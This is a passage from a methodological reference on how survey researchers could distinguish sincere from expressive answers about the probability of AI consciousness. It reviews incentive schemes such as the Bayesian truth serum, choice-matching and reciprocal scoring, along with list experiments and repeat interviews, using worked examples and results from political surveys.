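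Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers come closest to testing this directly. They made giving an email address optional, and about 20% of respondents gave none. These anonymous respondents answered much like the others, including on AI. The only reliable difference was that anonymous respondents were less likely to tick "agnostic/other" when asked which theories were most promising.

This is mild evidence against widespread misreporting. With only about 50 anonymous respondents, even a difference of 20 percentage points on future AI could easily have gone undetected. Respondents also chose whether to be anonymous, and even those who gave an address answered in confidence. Someone who would adjust her stated views in a lecture might see no need to do so on a form that only two researchers will read.

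Confidentiality doesn't remove every motive to misreport, either. Political surveys are usually confidential, but some partisans still answer to show support for their side. Experts have a further motive, because others will cite the results as expert opinion. In a survey of 67 people, a participant who privately thinks 20% but answers 90% raises the average by about one percentage point. She would usually move the median much less, which is one reason to prefer medians in small expert surveys.

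### What a commercial or professional interest shows

Clancy argues in *Attribution and Actualisation of Consciousness in AI* (2026) that conflicting incentives can lead people to be dishonest about AI consciousness, and that companies may profit from systems that imitate conscious behavior. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what anyone has done. Companies' incentives also differ. A company that sells AI companions may want customers to feel that the AI is conscious, while a company that sells automated office work may prefer that nobody asks whether its AI can suffer. A critic can therefore find a motive for almost any stated probability, high or low, so we can't use motives alone to identify which answers are false.

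Even when the interest clearly favors one answer, we can't tell from it how many people are misreporting. For example, 90 of 100 employees at a company that would benefit from low numbers might publicly put the probability that current AI is conscious below 5%, while the other 10 put it higher. If 80 of the 100 sincerely think it is below 5% and half of the other 20 hide their view, then 10 of the 90 low answers are misreports. If only 30 sincerely think it is below 5% and 60 of the other 70 hide their view, then 60 of the 90 are misreports. The public record and the company's interest are the same in both cases.

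The first case is easy to imagine because people choose their employers. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that language models suffer may not want a job training them, so a company can end up full of sincere skeptics without pressuring anyone. Employees whose salaries depend on the answer may also come to believe what is convenient for them.

Academics can have a stake in how likely conscious AI seems. A philosopher who studies AI welfare will find it easier to attract funding if people think it is likely, and a neuroscientist who has spent 30 years on a theory that rules it out has a reputation to protect. These interests justify asking whether experts would state different probabilities if candor carried no risk or were rewarded, but not replacing a stated 3% with a number we suppose the expert really believes.

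## Can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the answer?

Researchers can pay people for honest probabilities if they will eventually learn the answer. Suppose they ask Ana, the hypothetical engineer who put AI consciousness at 5%, how likely it is to rain tomorrow. They pay her a dollar minus the square of her error, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If she believes the chance is 30%, she can expect to lose 21 cents by saying 30% and 27 cents by saying 5%, and 30% is her best answer. Economists call a payment formula a proper scoring rule if someone who cares only about the payment does best by stating her true credence.

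The formula needs a 1 or a 0, and nobody knows which is right for AI consciousness. If researchers used their own opinion as the answer key (the answers a survey counts as correct), they would be paying Ana to guess what they think.

### Paying people to match an unknown key

A simple model, which is this reference's own, shows how such a payment would affect stated credences. Ana's sincere credence is p and she reports r. Misstating her view costs her k(r − p)² in discomfort, where k is her concern for honesty. She expects the answer key to favor a credence of s, so she also expects to lose m(r − s)² in payment, where m is the size of the payment. Finally, she gains cr from expressing her camp's view. The expressive pull c is positive if her camp likes high numbers and negative if it likes low ones. Reporting r is therefore worth

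cr − k(r − p)² − m(r − s)²

This is highest where its slope, c − 2k(r − p) − 2m(r − s), is zero, which gives

r = (kp + ms + c/2)/(k + m)

If the result falls below 0 or above 1, she reports 0 or 1. With no expressive pull, her report is a weighted average of what she thinks and what she expects the researchers to think.

Suppose people who use AI companions sincerely put the probability at 0.30 and engineers sincerely put it at 0.05. Nobody is cheering, so c = 0. Both groups expect the key to favor 0.05, and k = m = 1. The companion users report (0.30 + 0.05)/2 = 0.175 and the engineers report 0.05. Payment halves the gap, from 25 percentage points to 12.5, even though everyone would have answered truthfully without it. Anyone who treated the smaller gap as evidence of insincerity would wrongly conclude that half of the original gap was insincere.

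The same numbers can also come from companion users who privately agree with the engineers but like giving high answers:

| Group | Sincere credence (p) | Expressive pull (c) | Unpaid report | Paid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users who mean it | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Companion users who are cheering | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| Engineers | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Larger payments would not help distinguish the two kinds of companion user. In the formula, p and c affect the report only through the sum p + c/(2k), which equals the person's unpaid report. If both camps have the same k, m and s, payment multiplies the gap between their reports by k/(k + m), whether the gap is sincere, expressive or a mixture.

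Payment works better when there is a real answer that respondents trust, because each person then expects the answer key to match her own credence (s = p). When paid, the sincere companion users would still report 0.30, while the cheering ones would drop to 0.175. So an experiment that pays for correct answers is informative only if respondents believe the key is true.

Paying people for their answers when there is no answer key can even create a gap between groups that believe the same thing. Suppose everyone sincerely puts the probability of AI consciousness at 0.10, but companion users think the researchers favor 0.30 and engineers think they favor 0.02. With k = m = 1, the groups report 0.20 and 0.06. Researchers could ask people what they think the researchers believe and check whether paid answers move toward it. This would reveal the problem but wouldn't recover anyone's sincere credence.

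### Betting on what happens next

When there is no agreed answer to score against, researchers can instead pay people for correctly predicting something that events will settle. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used this method to study Donald Trump's claim that fraud had cost him the 2020 election. They couldn't score answers about the fraud itself to everyone's satisfaction, but Trump's allies were also predicting that proof of fraud would keep him in office, which could be checked.

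In late November 2020, Graham and Yair asked about 930 Republicans who would be president on January 21. They then let each person choose one of two tickets for a $100 drawing. One ticket could win if Trump was president that day, and the other could win if Joe Biden was. Without money at stake, 26.6% predicted Trump, but only 20.9% bet on him. About a fifth of those who predicted Trump apparently didn't think he was more likely than Biden to be president.

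By July 2021, there were rumors that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned about 2,000 Republicans either to make an unpaid prediction about whether he would or to choose a ticket for a $500 drawing. In the prediction group, 14.9% backed his return, compared with 14.5% in the ticket group. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted his return were sincere.

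That estimate may be too high. About 8% of Democrats also said that Trump would return, whether or not they were offered money, and many of them were presumably clicking carelessly. If Republicans were equally careless, only about 7 of the 14.9 points came from people who meant to give that answer. The experiment can't rule out that payment reduced the figure by 3 points, which would be more than two-fifths of those 7 points. The stakes were also low, since a ticket was worth about ten cents if each study drew one winner from all its participants. When the unpaid group chose tickets afterwards, 13.8% backed Trump's return, but they may have stuck to their earlier predictions for the sake of consistency.

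A bet also measures a different belief from the one researchers care about. Graham and Yair call the beliefs behind their bets "tangent" beliefs. Someone might be certain that fraud decided the election and still bet on Biden, because she expects the courts to ignore the evidence. Democrats and Republicans still disagreed when Allcott and colleagues paid them to predict confirmed COVID-19 cases. Those predictions were closer to the belief being studied, since someone who thinks a virus is spreading quickly should predict more cases, but they also depend partly on how much testing someone expects.

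For AI consciousness, the connection between the bet and the belief could be very weak. Let a be the probability Ana gives to some event if a current AI system is conscious, and b the probability she gives it if none is. Her overall probability for the event should be

ap + b(1 − p)

A one-point change in p therefore changes her bet by only a − b points. Suppose the event is that a national legislature passes an AI welfare law by 2030, and everyone gives this a 12% chance if some current system is conscious and a 10% chance if none is. The two chances are close because the law depends mostly on what voters and politicians think, and they could be wrong in either direction. Someone with p = 0.30 should then put the law's chances at 10.6%, and someone with p = 0.05 should say 10.1%. Their 25-point disagreement about consciousness produces only a half-point difference between their bets, which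 is far too small for a survey to detect.

Trump's return was a better subject for a bet because hardly anyone who rejected the fraud story would have expected it. Bets about AI would likewise work best when people make a prediction as part of their case. If a group says that chatbots are plainly conscious and that a leading laboratory will admit it within two years, researchers can offer its members a bet on the admission. Members who decline may still believe the chatbots are conscious, but they probably don't believe everything they have been saying.

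Researchers also have to offer bets before the outcome is known. Graham and Yair regret that, while rumors about Barack Obama's birthplace were circulating, nobody offered bets on whether he would release his birth certificate.

### Predicting what experts will say

Researchers could also pay the public for accurately predicting the results of a later expert survey, such as how many respondents would tick current AI systems in a 2030 repeat of Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers' survey. Or they could survey the experts first, keep the results secret, and pay members of the public a few days after they answer. The quicker version seems better for an ordinary survey, since a promise of two dollars in 2030 gives people little reason to think hard today.

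These predictions measure what someone thinks experts believe, which is sometimes a good guide to what she believes herself. Suppose Ana would adopt whatever average probability specialists gave in 2035. Her best forecast of that average should then equal the probability she gives now. If she thought 5% but expected them to say 20%, she would expect to raise her own estimate later, and she might as well raise it now.

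But many people have reasons not to defer to specialists. Ana may think that people who study machine consciousness chose the subject because they already expected to find it. She can then sincerely put the probability at 5% while predicting that specialists will say 20%. A companion user might also predict 20% but put the probability at 50%, because she thinks specialists are too cautious to admit what they have seen. If both were paid to predict the specialists' answer, they would both say 20% without changing their views about AI, and their agreement wouldn't show that either had been insincere.

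Predictions of expert opinion are more useful for testing what each camp says about experts. If skeptics claim that no serious scientist believes in machine consciousness, but their estimate of how many do rises when money is at stake, some of them were probably exaggerating. Researchers could use the usual method of paying for correct answers, because both camps can accept the expert survey as the standard.

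### Two groups that predict each other

In reciprocal scoring, researchers divide people into two groups, ask both the same question, and pay each group for accurately predicting the other's median answer. Researchers can do this without ever learning the correct answer. They hope each group will expect the other to think carefully, which would make working out the truth the best way to predict the other's answer.

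That hope is reasonable if the people in both groups are good at forecasting and have seen the same evidence. But each group also needs to expect the other to think carefully, because any number that both groups expect will also earn the full payment. If each group thinks the other will say 5% because that is the respectable answer, both can say 5% and collect the money, even if everyone privately thinks 20%.

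With two camps, reciprocal scoring would shrink an honest disagreement even more than the unknown key did. In the earlier example, the companion users' honest answer is 0.30 and the engineers' is 0.05. With k = m = 1, no expressive pull, and each camp correctly predicting what the other will report, each camp reports the average of its own honest answer and the other camp's reported answer. The companion users then report about 0.217 and the engineers about 0.133, so the gap falls from 25 points to about 8.

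Researchers could instead mix the camps and divide everyone at random. Each half would then predict roughly the same overall median, so people who cared only about money would give similar answers however much they disagreed about AI. Reciprocal scoring might produce a sensible group forecast this way, but it measures what people expect others to answer, so it can't recover the individual credences researchers need to study signaling.

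### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Respondents also predict others' answers in the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, but researchers use the predictions to score each respondent's own answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents predicted. The method suits multiple-choice questions, so researchers who want credences have to divide them into bands. For example, they could ask whether the probability that some current AI system is conscious is above 10%.

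Let xₖ be the share of people who give answer k, and let gₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) Let yⱼ be a respondent's own prediction for each possible answer j. If she gives answer k, she scores

ln(xₖ/gₖ) + α[x₁ ln(y₁/x₁) + x₂ ln(y₂/x₂) + …]

The first part is the information score, which rewards surprisingly common answers. The part in brackets is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise, so it rewards accurate predictions. Researchers choose α, a positive number that sets how much those predictions count.

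Suppose everyone predicts that 10% will say "yes", and 20% do. People who said "yes" get an information score of ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69, and people who said "no" get ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12. Everyone also loses about 0.04 for the inaccurate prediction if α = 1. The people who said "yes" score higher even though they are a small minority.

Nobody knows these results while answering, so a respondent has to guess which answer will be surprisingly common. According to Prelec's theory, her own opinion is her best clue. People who hold a view know of at least one person who holds it, themselves, so they should expect it to be more widespread than others do. Everyone else will therefore tend to underestimate how common it is.

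Another example shows how this rewards honesty. Suppose everyone begins by thinking it equally likely that 20% or 60% of respondents privately put the probability above 10%. Ana privately puts the probability at 20%, so her honest answer is "yes". She is three times as likely to hold that view if 60% of respondents share it as if 20% do, so she now gives the 60% case a probability of 75%. She therefore predicts that 50% of people will say "yes". By the same reasoning, someone whose honest answer is "no" predicts that 33% will.

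If everyone else answers honestly and 60% say "yes", a "yes" scores 0.34 and a "no" scores −0.34. If only 20% say "yes", a "yes" scores −0.59 and a "no" scores 0.24. Ana thinks the first case is 75% likely, so she expects 0.11 from "yes" and −0.19 from "no". Someone whose honest answer is "no" expects 0.05 from saying so and −0.28 from saying "yes". Both expect a higher score from telling the truth, and neither has to know which answer is correct.

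The argument depends on several assumptions. The sample must be large enough that one person can't noticeably change the results. Everyone must begin with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, then update them by the rules of probability, so that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion about everyone else. Respondents must care only about their expected score. Honesty is the best strategy only if other respondents are honest too.

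### Tests of the truth serum

The most encouraging results come from questions where respondents know the truth about themselves or something they have just seen. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, mainly used recognition questions and found that the serum made answers more honest. In a larger study of 8,765 participants, Frank and colleagues (2017) asked some of them to report coin flips. The researchers knew how often each result should come up, so they could detect lying in the group without identifying individual liars. The serum's instructions made the reports more honest.

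People asked to report a coin flip know the result and can tell the truth or lie. The tests closest to AI consciousness use philosophical questions, on which people may not have a settled view. In *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, Schoenegger (2021) asked 402 people seven such questions, including whether torture can be permissible, what makes a statement true, and whether people are responsible for their actions. About half received ordinary instructions. The rest read that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would receive a £1 bonus. They also predicted how others would answer.

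One test found that the groups answered differently on four of the seven questions, but it treated the ordinary group's answers as an exact benchmark. Those answers came from only 191 people and were subject to chance. A test that allowed for this found differences on two questions, and a third kind of test found none. The answers also didn't shift in a consistent direction, moving toward the middle of the scale on one question and toward the ends on others.

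*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, repeated the experiment with 706 people. Reviewers approved the plan before any data were collected, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. This time, none of the seven questions showed a significant difference between the serum and ordinary payment. The question about modesty missed the significance threshold by six millionths, but it had not shown a clear effect in the first study.

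So chance probably explains much of the original result, though Schoenegger and Verheyen note that their study could have missed small effects. Their study also can't show how well the serum works when people want to lie, because few people have a reason to misreport their opinion on the nature of truth to an anonymous survey. If nearly everyone was already honest, even a perfect method would have made no difference to the answers.

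In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements that people might be embarrassed to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and a claim that doctors spend too much time treating sick older people. Agreement was lower with the serum, although more honest answers should have raised it. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 with ordinary payment and about 23 with the serum, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

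All the groups in this experiment made predictions about other people, so the prediction task can't explain the fall. The researchers suggest that respondents may have tried to please whoever was checking their answers. This resembles the model of payment without an answer key, in which people move toward the answer they think the researchers favor. But the researchers may also have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. The sample was mostly young adults, who might not be embarrassed to agree that "younger people are usually more productive", and some people may have rejected the statement after thinking harder about it. The result is strong evidence that the instructions changed people's answers, but only weak evidence about whether they made them more or less honest.

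All these tests have another problem as evidence for Prelec's theory. Participants usually don't see the formula, only a statement that an algorithm detects honesty. As Schoenegger acknowledges, any effect then comes from the instructions. People who are told that honesty pays may respond the same way whether the Bayesian truth serum or a coin toss determines the bonus.

### Choice-matching

In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) propose a method with a simpler rule. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and do another task, such as predicting how many people will choose each answer. The summary in the Tinbergen Institute's *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2017) describes a score that combines the accuracy of a person's own prediction with the average accuracy of the people who gave the same answer.

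In the earlier example, people whose honest answer was "yes" predicted that 50% would say "yes", and people whose honest answer was "no" predicted 33%. Ana thinks 50% is the best prediction, so she expects the people who predict it to do well, and she joins them by answering "yes". If researchers score predictions by squared error, she expects an average loss of 0.030 for people who say "yes" and 0.058 for people who say "no". For the same reason, a person who thinks 33% is the best prediction would rather answer "no".

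Researchers could explain this rule to respondents in a sentence or two, without logarithms or claims about an algorithm that detects honesty: "Part of your bonus depends on how well people who gave your answer predict the results." That makes choice-matching more attractive than the truth serum for a survey of the public. It also doesn't require everyone to start with the same beliefs about others. It rewards honesty as long as people with the same true answer have sufficiently similar beliefs and people with different true answers have different beliefs. In an appendix, Cvitanić and colleagues show that the second condition usually holds if respondents are like random draws from a population whose makeup nobody knows for certain.

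These mathematical results assume that people understand their incentives and respond to them. They make choice-matching worth trying on questions about AI consciousness, but they don't show that it would work better there than the truth serum has on philosophical questions.

### When camps expect different things of other people

The assumptions behind both methods could easily fail in surveys about AI consciousness. Engineers may know mostly skeptics, while people in online communities for AI companions may know mostly believers. Each group will then have its own idea of what the average respondent thinks, and opinions about how mistaken other people are.

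Suppose Ana's honest answer is "yes". She expects only 10% of respondents to say "yes", but she thinks media coverage has led everyone to overestimate that share, with a typical prediction of 30%. Under the truth serum, she expects "yes" to score ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10 and "no" to score ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25, so she expects to earn more by hiding her view. This couldn't happen if everyone had started with the same beliefs, because someone whose honest answer is "yes" would then never expect others to predict more "yes" answers than she does.

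Choice-matching can fail in the same situation. Suppose most people who say "yes" are companion users who predict that 60% of respondents will say "yes", while most people who say "no" are engineers who predict 10%. Ana's honest answer is "yes", but she works among engineers and her prediction, 15%, is close to theirs. She expects the engineers' predictions to be much more accurate than the companion users', so she has a reason to answer "no" and have her bonus depend on the engineers.

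Researchers could check for this problem using the predictions they collect. Within each camp, people who say "yes" should predict more "yes" answers than people who say "no". If they don't, researchers have little reason to trust the scores. Researchers could also score each camp separately, which makes it more plausible that the people scored together start with similar beliefs. That would require large samples from both camps, and someone like Ana, who belongs to one camp but privately agrees with the other, would still be hard to place.

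A camp can also sustain a shared pretense. Suppose 200 engineers are asked whether the probability is above 10%. They all privately think it is, but expect one another to say "no". Schoenegger and Verheyen required every prediction to be at least 1%, so suppose each engineer predicts that 1% will say "yes". If only one engineer, Ana, tells the truth, "yes" makes up 0.5% of the answers and she scores ln(0.005/0.01) = −0.69. If she had said "no", she would have scored about 0.01. Under the serum, honesty is a good strategy when others are honest, but someone who expects the others to pretend can score higher by pretending too.

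### Small bonuses and rules people don't understand

Even if Ana expects honesty to raise her score, she may care more about supporting her camp. In the worked example, saying "no" to please her colleagues would lose her about 0.30 points, or about 3 cents if each point were worth 10 cents. Real bonuses have been of a similar size. In Schoenegger's study, the top third of participants earned £1 for seven questions, which averages about 5p per question across all participants. Neville and Williams also paid an average of about 5p per question.

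These studies paid everyone above a certain rank, but the theory assumes that people want the highest expected score. When only the top third earns a bonus, a participant who thinks she is slightly behind may do better with a risky answer that could score very high, even if it lowers her expected score. Paying a fixed amount per point would fit the theory better, although researchers might have to give people a starting sum and subtract from it for negative scores.

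Offering more money would help if people trusted the method and were knowingly misreporting. But in political surveys, larger payments haven't reliably produced smaller partisan gaps. If respondents misunderstand the method, a larger bonus may only make them try harder to guess what the researchers want.

Participants are likely to misunderstand the scoring rule. Neville and Williams divided their survey into two parts and paid one group its first bonus at the midpoint, to show that the promise was genuine. The early payment made no detectable difference to answers, but it may have confused people. Only 76% of that group could say what share of participants would earn a bonus, compared with 96% of those who were paid everything at the end. Those participants had to understand only rank and timing, which are much easier to grasp than a geometric mean of other people's predictions.

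Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* reviews experiments on whether methods that reward honesty in theory also do so in practice, when people reason imperfectly or have unusual preferences. Researchers should run such a test before using a truth serum to judge sincerity about AI. The Florida voters who denied having voted by mail would be good subjects, because some had a political motive to misreport and the state's records show what they did. If the truth serum or choice-matching made them more candid than an ordinary bonus did, researchers would have a reason to try either successful method on questions without records. If a method failed there, its effect on stated credences about AI would be nearly impossible to interpret.

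The prediction task could also change the opinions that researchers want to measure. Schoenegger and Verheyen found a shift in answers to one of the seven questions when people predicted others' answers without a bonus for honesty. The evidence is weak because this comparison wasn't in their original plan, but the concern is sensible. An engineer who has to estimate what her colleagues would say will probably think about them just before giving her own answer. Asking for predictions only after she has given all her answers prevents this, though she may still expect the prediction task if the instructions mention it.

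Paying for honesty also can't correct congenial inference. If Ana believes her 5% only because one-sided considerations came to mind, she would still report 5% under a truth serum that worked perfectly, and she would earn her bonus because that answer is honest. To learn whether she would answer differently after considering the other side, researchers have to get her to consider it before she answers.

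## Which other survey designs could separate belief from signaling?

Researchers could try to get a more candid answer from Ana by asking her to be honest, giving her another way to side with her colleagues, or hiding her answer even from themselves. They could test whether her 5% came from one-sided considerations by having her recall the other side's reasons before she answers. None of these methods requires knowing the correct answer. Political scientists have tried most of them on questions about elections, the economy and dating. Researchers would need to adapt them for AI consciousness and should pilot them first.

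### Asking people to be honest

Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies includes nine that asked respondents to answer honestly or accurately, or to pledge to do so. On average, these requests shrank the partisan gap by about 2% of the scale, a third as much as paying for correct answers did. The effect varied little between studies, so requests seem to reduce the gap slightly on many topics.

In September 2021, Graham and Yair tested two requests for sincere answers. They asked 5,005 people whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election only because of voter fraud, on a scale from 0 ("definitely would have won either way") to 1 ("definitely due to voter fraud"). One group first read a request to put their feelings aside and say what they believed to be true. Another group read the same request and a statement that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe, which hinted that the researchers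 might notice.

Republicans averaged 0.404 without a request. The plain request lowered the average by 0.005 and the version with the hint raised it by 0.019, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The data are also consistent with the plain request lowering the average by about 0.04, so the experiment could have missed a small amount of cheering.

Both requests may also have been too weak. Three experiments have compared requests with payment. Payment worked no better in two and considerably better in the third, though part of that advantage may have come from people looking up answers.

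Requests may also change what people think a question is asking. In a working paper, Prior, Sood and Khanna concluded that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as opinion questions unless something motivates them to do otherwise. Ana might similarly read "How likely is it that some AI system is conscious?" as "What do you think of people who believe chatbots have feelings?" A request for an AI survey could say:

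"Many people have strong feelings about AI and about people who think it may be conscious. Whatever yours are, please give the probability you think is right, even if people you respect would disagree."

Both camps should read the same words, and the words shouldn't suggest that either high or low numbers are suspicious.

### Letting people express the feeling first

A survey can first ask about a feeling that respondents would otherwise express in their answer to the next question. David Gal and Derek Rucker give the example of a restaurant with terrible food and excellent service. A customer who can rate only the service may call it terrible to complain about the food. If she can rate the food first, she has less reason to underrate the service.

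*How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?* (Yair and Huber, 2021) suggests that partisans may rate members of the other party as less attractive partly to express partisan feelings. Yair and Huber repeated an earlier study of attractiveness but let people express those feelings in other questions, such as a rating of the potential partner's values, and the gap in attractiveness ratings shrank substantially. They recommend this method for questions with no objective answer to check against, so it seems well suited to AI consciousness.

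Graham's reanalysis of 12 studies is less encouraging. Unasked questions shrank partisan gaps by about 2% of the scale on average, but the effect varied between studies, and one estimate showed a statistically significant widening. Graham found consistent evidence of expressive responding in only one of the five articles that used the method. The evidence was among the weakest for dating preferences, which only Yair and Huber had studied. He notes that they focused on subgroups, which may explain why his overall estimate looks less favorable.

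Two versions of the method also failed to make Republicans less likely to say that fraud decided the 2020 election. Graham and Yair thought that some Republicans might really want to say that some fraud had occurred, and others that electing Biden was a mistake. So they let one group say how much fraud there had been and another say whether the country had chosen wrongly.

Adding a question so that people can express their views separately probably works only if it matches what they want to express. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair studied how well people distinguish factual statements from opinions. Partisans often call an opinion a fact when they agree with it, but they do this less if they can first say whether they agree. For opinion statements, letting people agree or disagree helped more than letting them call the statement accurate or inaccurate, and for factual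 statements the reverse was true. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a loosely related question isn't enough.

For AI consciousness, researchers could first ask respondents how much they trust the companies that make chatbots. Someone who would otherwise say 1% to show that she doesn't believe their marketing should then have another way to show it. This may not help Ana, who mainly wants to show that she isn't gullible. A better question for her would be "How sensible do you find people who think today's chatbots are conscious?" Researchers could interview people in each camp to learn what they are tempted to express, then include a question for each common motive.

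These questions may also change beliefs. Rating AI companies could remind Ana of their hype and make her more skeptical, just as questions about inflation changed what people thought of the Monetary Control Bill. To check for this, researchers could ask a comparison group only whether they have heard of the same companies. If thinking about the companies is enough to change people's estimates, both groups should give similar numbers. If the change depends on expressing distrust, only the group that rated the companies should answer differently.

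The earlier questions should avoid describing an AI that feels. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People who read that the AI was sentient attributed more of a mind to it and gave AI in general more moral consideration. Asking "Would you be upset if someone insulted a chatbot that could feel pain?" just before a question about consciousness might therefore raise the estimates that the survey is meant to measure.

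Asking a related question first can also make the main question clearer. Someone who has just rated how intelligent chatbots are may realize that "conscious" must mean something else. She might then answer differently, even if she would have answered honestly without the earlier question. Defining subjective experience for everyone would remove most of this problem.

### Hiding each person's answer in a list

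In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half see an extra statement, and the difference between the two averages estimates how many people agree with it. For AI, the ordinary list might be:

- I used a chatbot this week.
- I have never used a chatbot.
- I have met the head of an AI company.

The extra statement could be "There is more than a 10% chance that some AI system today is conscious." If people agree with 1.15 statements on average without it and 1.37 with it, about 22% agree with the extra statement. If only 12% agree when asked directly, about 10% may have been hiding their view. The first two statements can't both be true of the same person, so hardly anyone will reveal their answer by agreeing with the whole list.

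Graham and Yair used a similar list to measure belief in the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. Among Republicans, 55.0% agreed when asked directly, and the estimate from the list was 52.7%. The 2.3-point difference had a standard error of 5.0, so the data are consistent with anything from about 12 points of exaggeration to 7 or 8 points of understatement.

Graham's reanalysis found no evidence of expressive responding in the list experiments, either separately or combined, perhaps partly because lists give such imprecise estimates. Lists also protect people only from others' judgment, so someone who says 0% because she enjoys siding with her colleagues can enjoy it just as much when nobody sees her answer. Even that protection may be incomplete, since another study found that interviewers' race still affected answers to lists in face-to-face surveys.

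List experiments are probably too imprecise for most surveys on AI consciousness. Graham and Yair's comparison used 2,064 Republicans, but a study like theirs would need about 16,000 people from a single camp to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the list and the direct question. A list experiment would also estimate only the share of people whose credence is above some threshold, not their average credence. It could still be useful in a workplace where openly taking AI consciousness seriously would badly hurt someone's standing, because more people there might be hiding their view.

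### Announcing a reward after people have read the question

Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tested late rewards with a question about guns. They showed people invented figures on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

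Crime fell in about 25% of the cities with a ban and 16% of those without one. These figures support the ban, although someone who glanced at the large number in the first cell might conclude the opposite. Other people saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the figures counted against the ban. After the table disappeared, a random half of the participants learned that they could earn 10 cents for correctly saying which conclusion it supported.

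In the first two studies, 41.0% of people who opposed concealed carry read the table correctly when it contradicted their view, and 55.5% did when it supported their view. The reward raised the first figure to 57.0% and eliminated the bias. Among supporters, the bias was 12.0 points without the reward and 13.9 with it. In a third study, which used only tables that contradicted people's views, accuracy again rose with the reward only among opponents, from 25.6% to 32.5%, though this could be chance.

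The reward reduced the bias by 18.3 points among opponents of concealed carry, with a standard error of 9.3, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The difference between opponents' and supporters' reactions to the reward could also be due to chance. These results therefore don't show that opponents were misreporting and supporters were sincere.

The timing doesn't fully isolate misreporting either. People offered the reward remembered the numbers no better than the others, so the reward probably didn't affect how they read the table. But Khanna and Sood acknowledge that it may have made unsure people guess more fairly. The reward also seemed to make people doubt unwelcome results more. On a credibility scale from 0 to 10, people offered the reward rated the study 0.42 points higher if they liked its result, compared with 0.08 points among the others.

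An AI survey could similarly reward people for correctly reading a table of evidence about AI consciousness. The table could come from an invented study of how accurately chatbots describe their own inner workings. Of the chatbots that claim to be conscious, 223 are accurate and 75 are not, and of those that deny it, 107 are accurate and 21 are not. The chatbots that deny being conscious are accurate more often (84% versus 75%), a result skeptics should like. Swapping the headings would give believers the result they prefer.

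If offering a reward after people have seen an unwelcome table makes one side's answers about it more accurate, some people on that side were probably misstating what they saw. But this wouldn't reveal how likely they think AI consciousness is, since an engineer could read the table correctly and still sincerely put the probability at 5%. Researchers should ask for these probabilities first, because the table might change the beliefs they want to measure, and tell people afterwards that the study was invented.

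The timing could also be useful without a reward. A survey could ask people to settle on a number for the AI consciousness question, then ask them to be honest only on the next page, where they enter it. Someone who changes her number at that point is more likely to be correcting a misreport than if she had read the request before she started thinking.

### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people twice can show how many have a settled view. Graham and Yair interviewed people twice about the 2020 election. Republicans who first said that Biden's victory was "definitely due to fraud" averaged 0.91 on the 0–1 scale the second time. Those who first said "probably" averaged 0.63, still on the side of fraud but closer to "not sure". Republicans who had been completely confident in Trump's earlier claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again.

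Democrats who said fraud had decided the 2020 election typically rejected the claim in the second interview. Many had presumably clicked carelessly or misread the question, so a single survey would have overestimated how many Democrats believed it.

An AI survey could ask the same people the same question, with the same definition, a month apart. Researchers should compare each person's two answers, because the average can barely change even when many individual answers do. Suppose half of the engineers say 2% and half say 8% in June, and everyone switches to the other answer in July. The average is 5% both times.

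Stable answers aren't necessarily sincere. Someone who says 5% out of loyalty will probably say it again if she is still loyal, and someone who always thinks of the same one-sided considerations may keep arriving at the same number. People with settled views may also change their answers because they have seen a new chatbot or read a good argument between surveys. Researchers could ask what changed their minds, or shorten the interval, though more people would then remember their first answer and repeat it.

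### What people would give up

Researchers might give more weight to respondents' behavior than to their answers. For example, they could give each respondent $10 and let her keep it or donate some of it to research on the welfare of AI systems. If skeptics donated as often as believers, we might suspect that the two groups' credences in AI consciousness were closer than they reported.

But a donation also depends on what people value. Let p be someone's credence, v the value she places on a dollar's worth of help if AI is conscious, and w the satisfaction she gets per dollar from supporting her side's cause, with v and w measured in dollars. If she thinks the donation does no good when AI isn't conscious, she gives a dollar when

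pv + w > 1

| Respondent | p | v | w | pv + w | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious skeptic | 0.05 | 30 | 0 | 1.5 | Gives |
| Unmoved believer | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | Keeps the money |
| Loyal skeptic | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 | Gives |

The cautious skeptic donates because the harm would be terrible if she were wrong, and the loyal skeptic donates because her friends run the campaign. The believer assigns a much higher probability than either of them but donates nothing. Anyone who inferred credences from these donations would rank the believer below both skeptics, or mistake the skeptics for believers and the believer for a skeptic.

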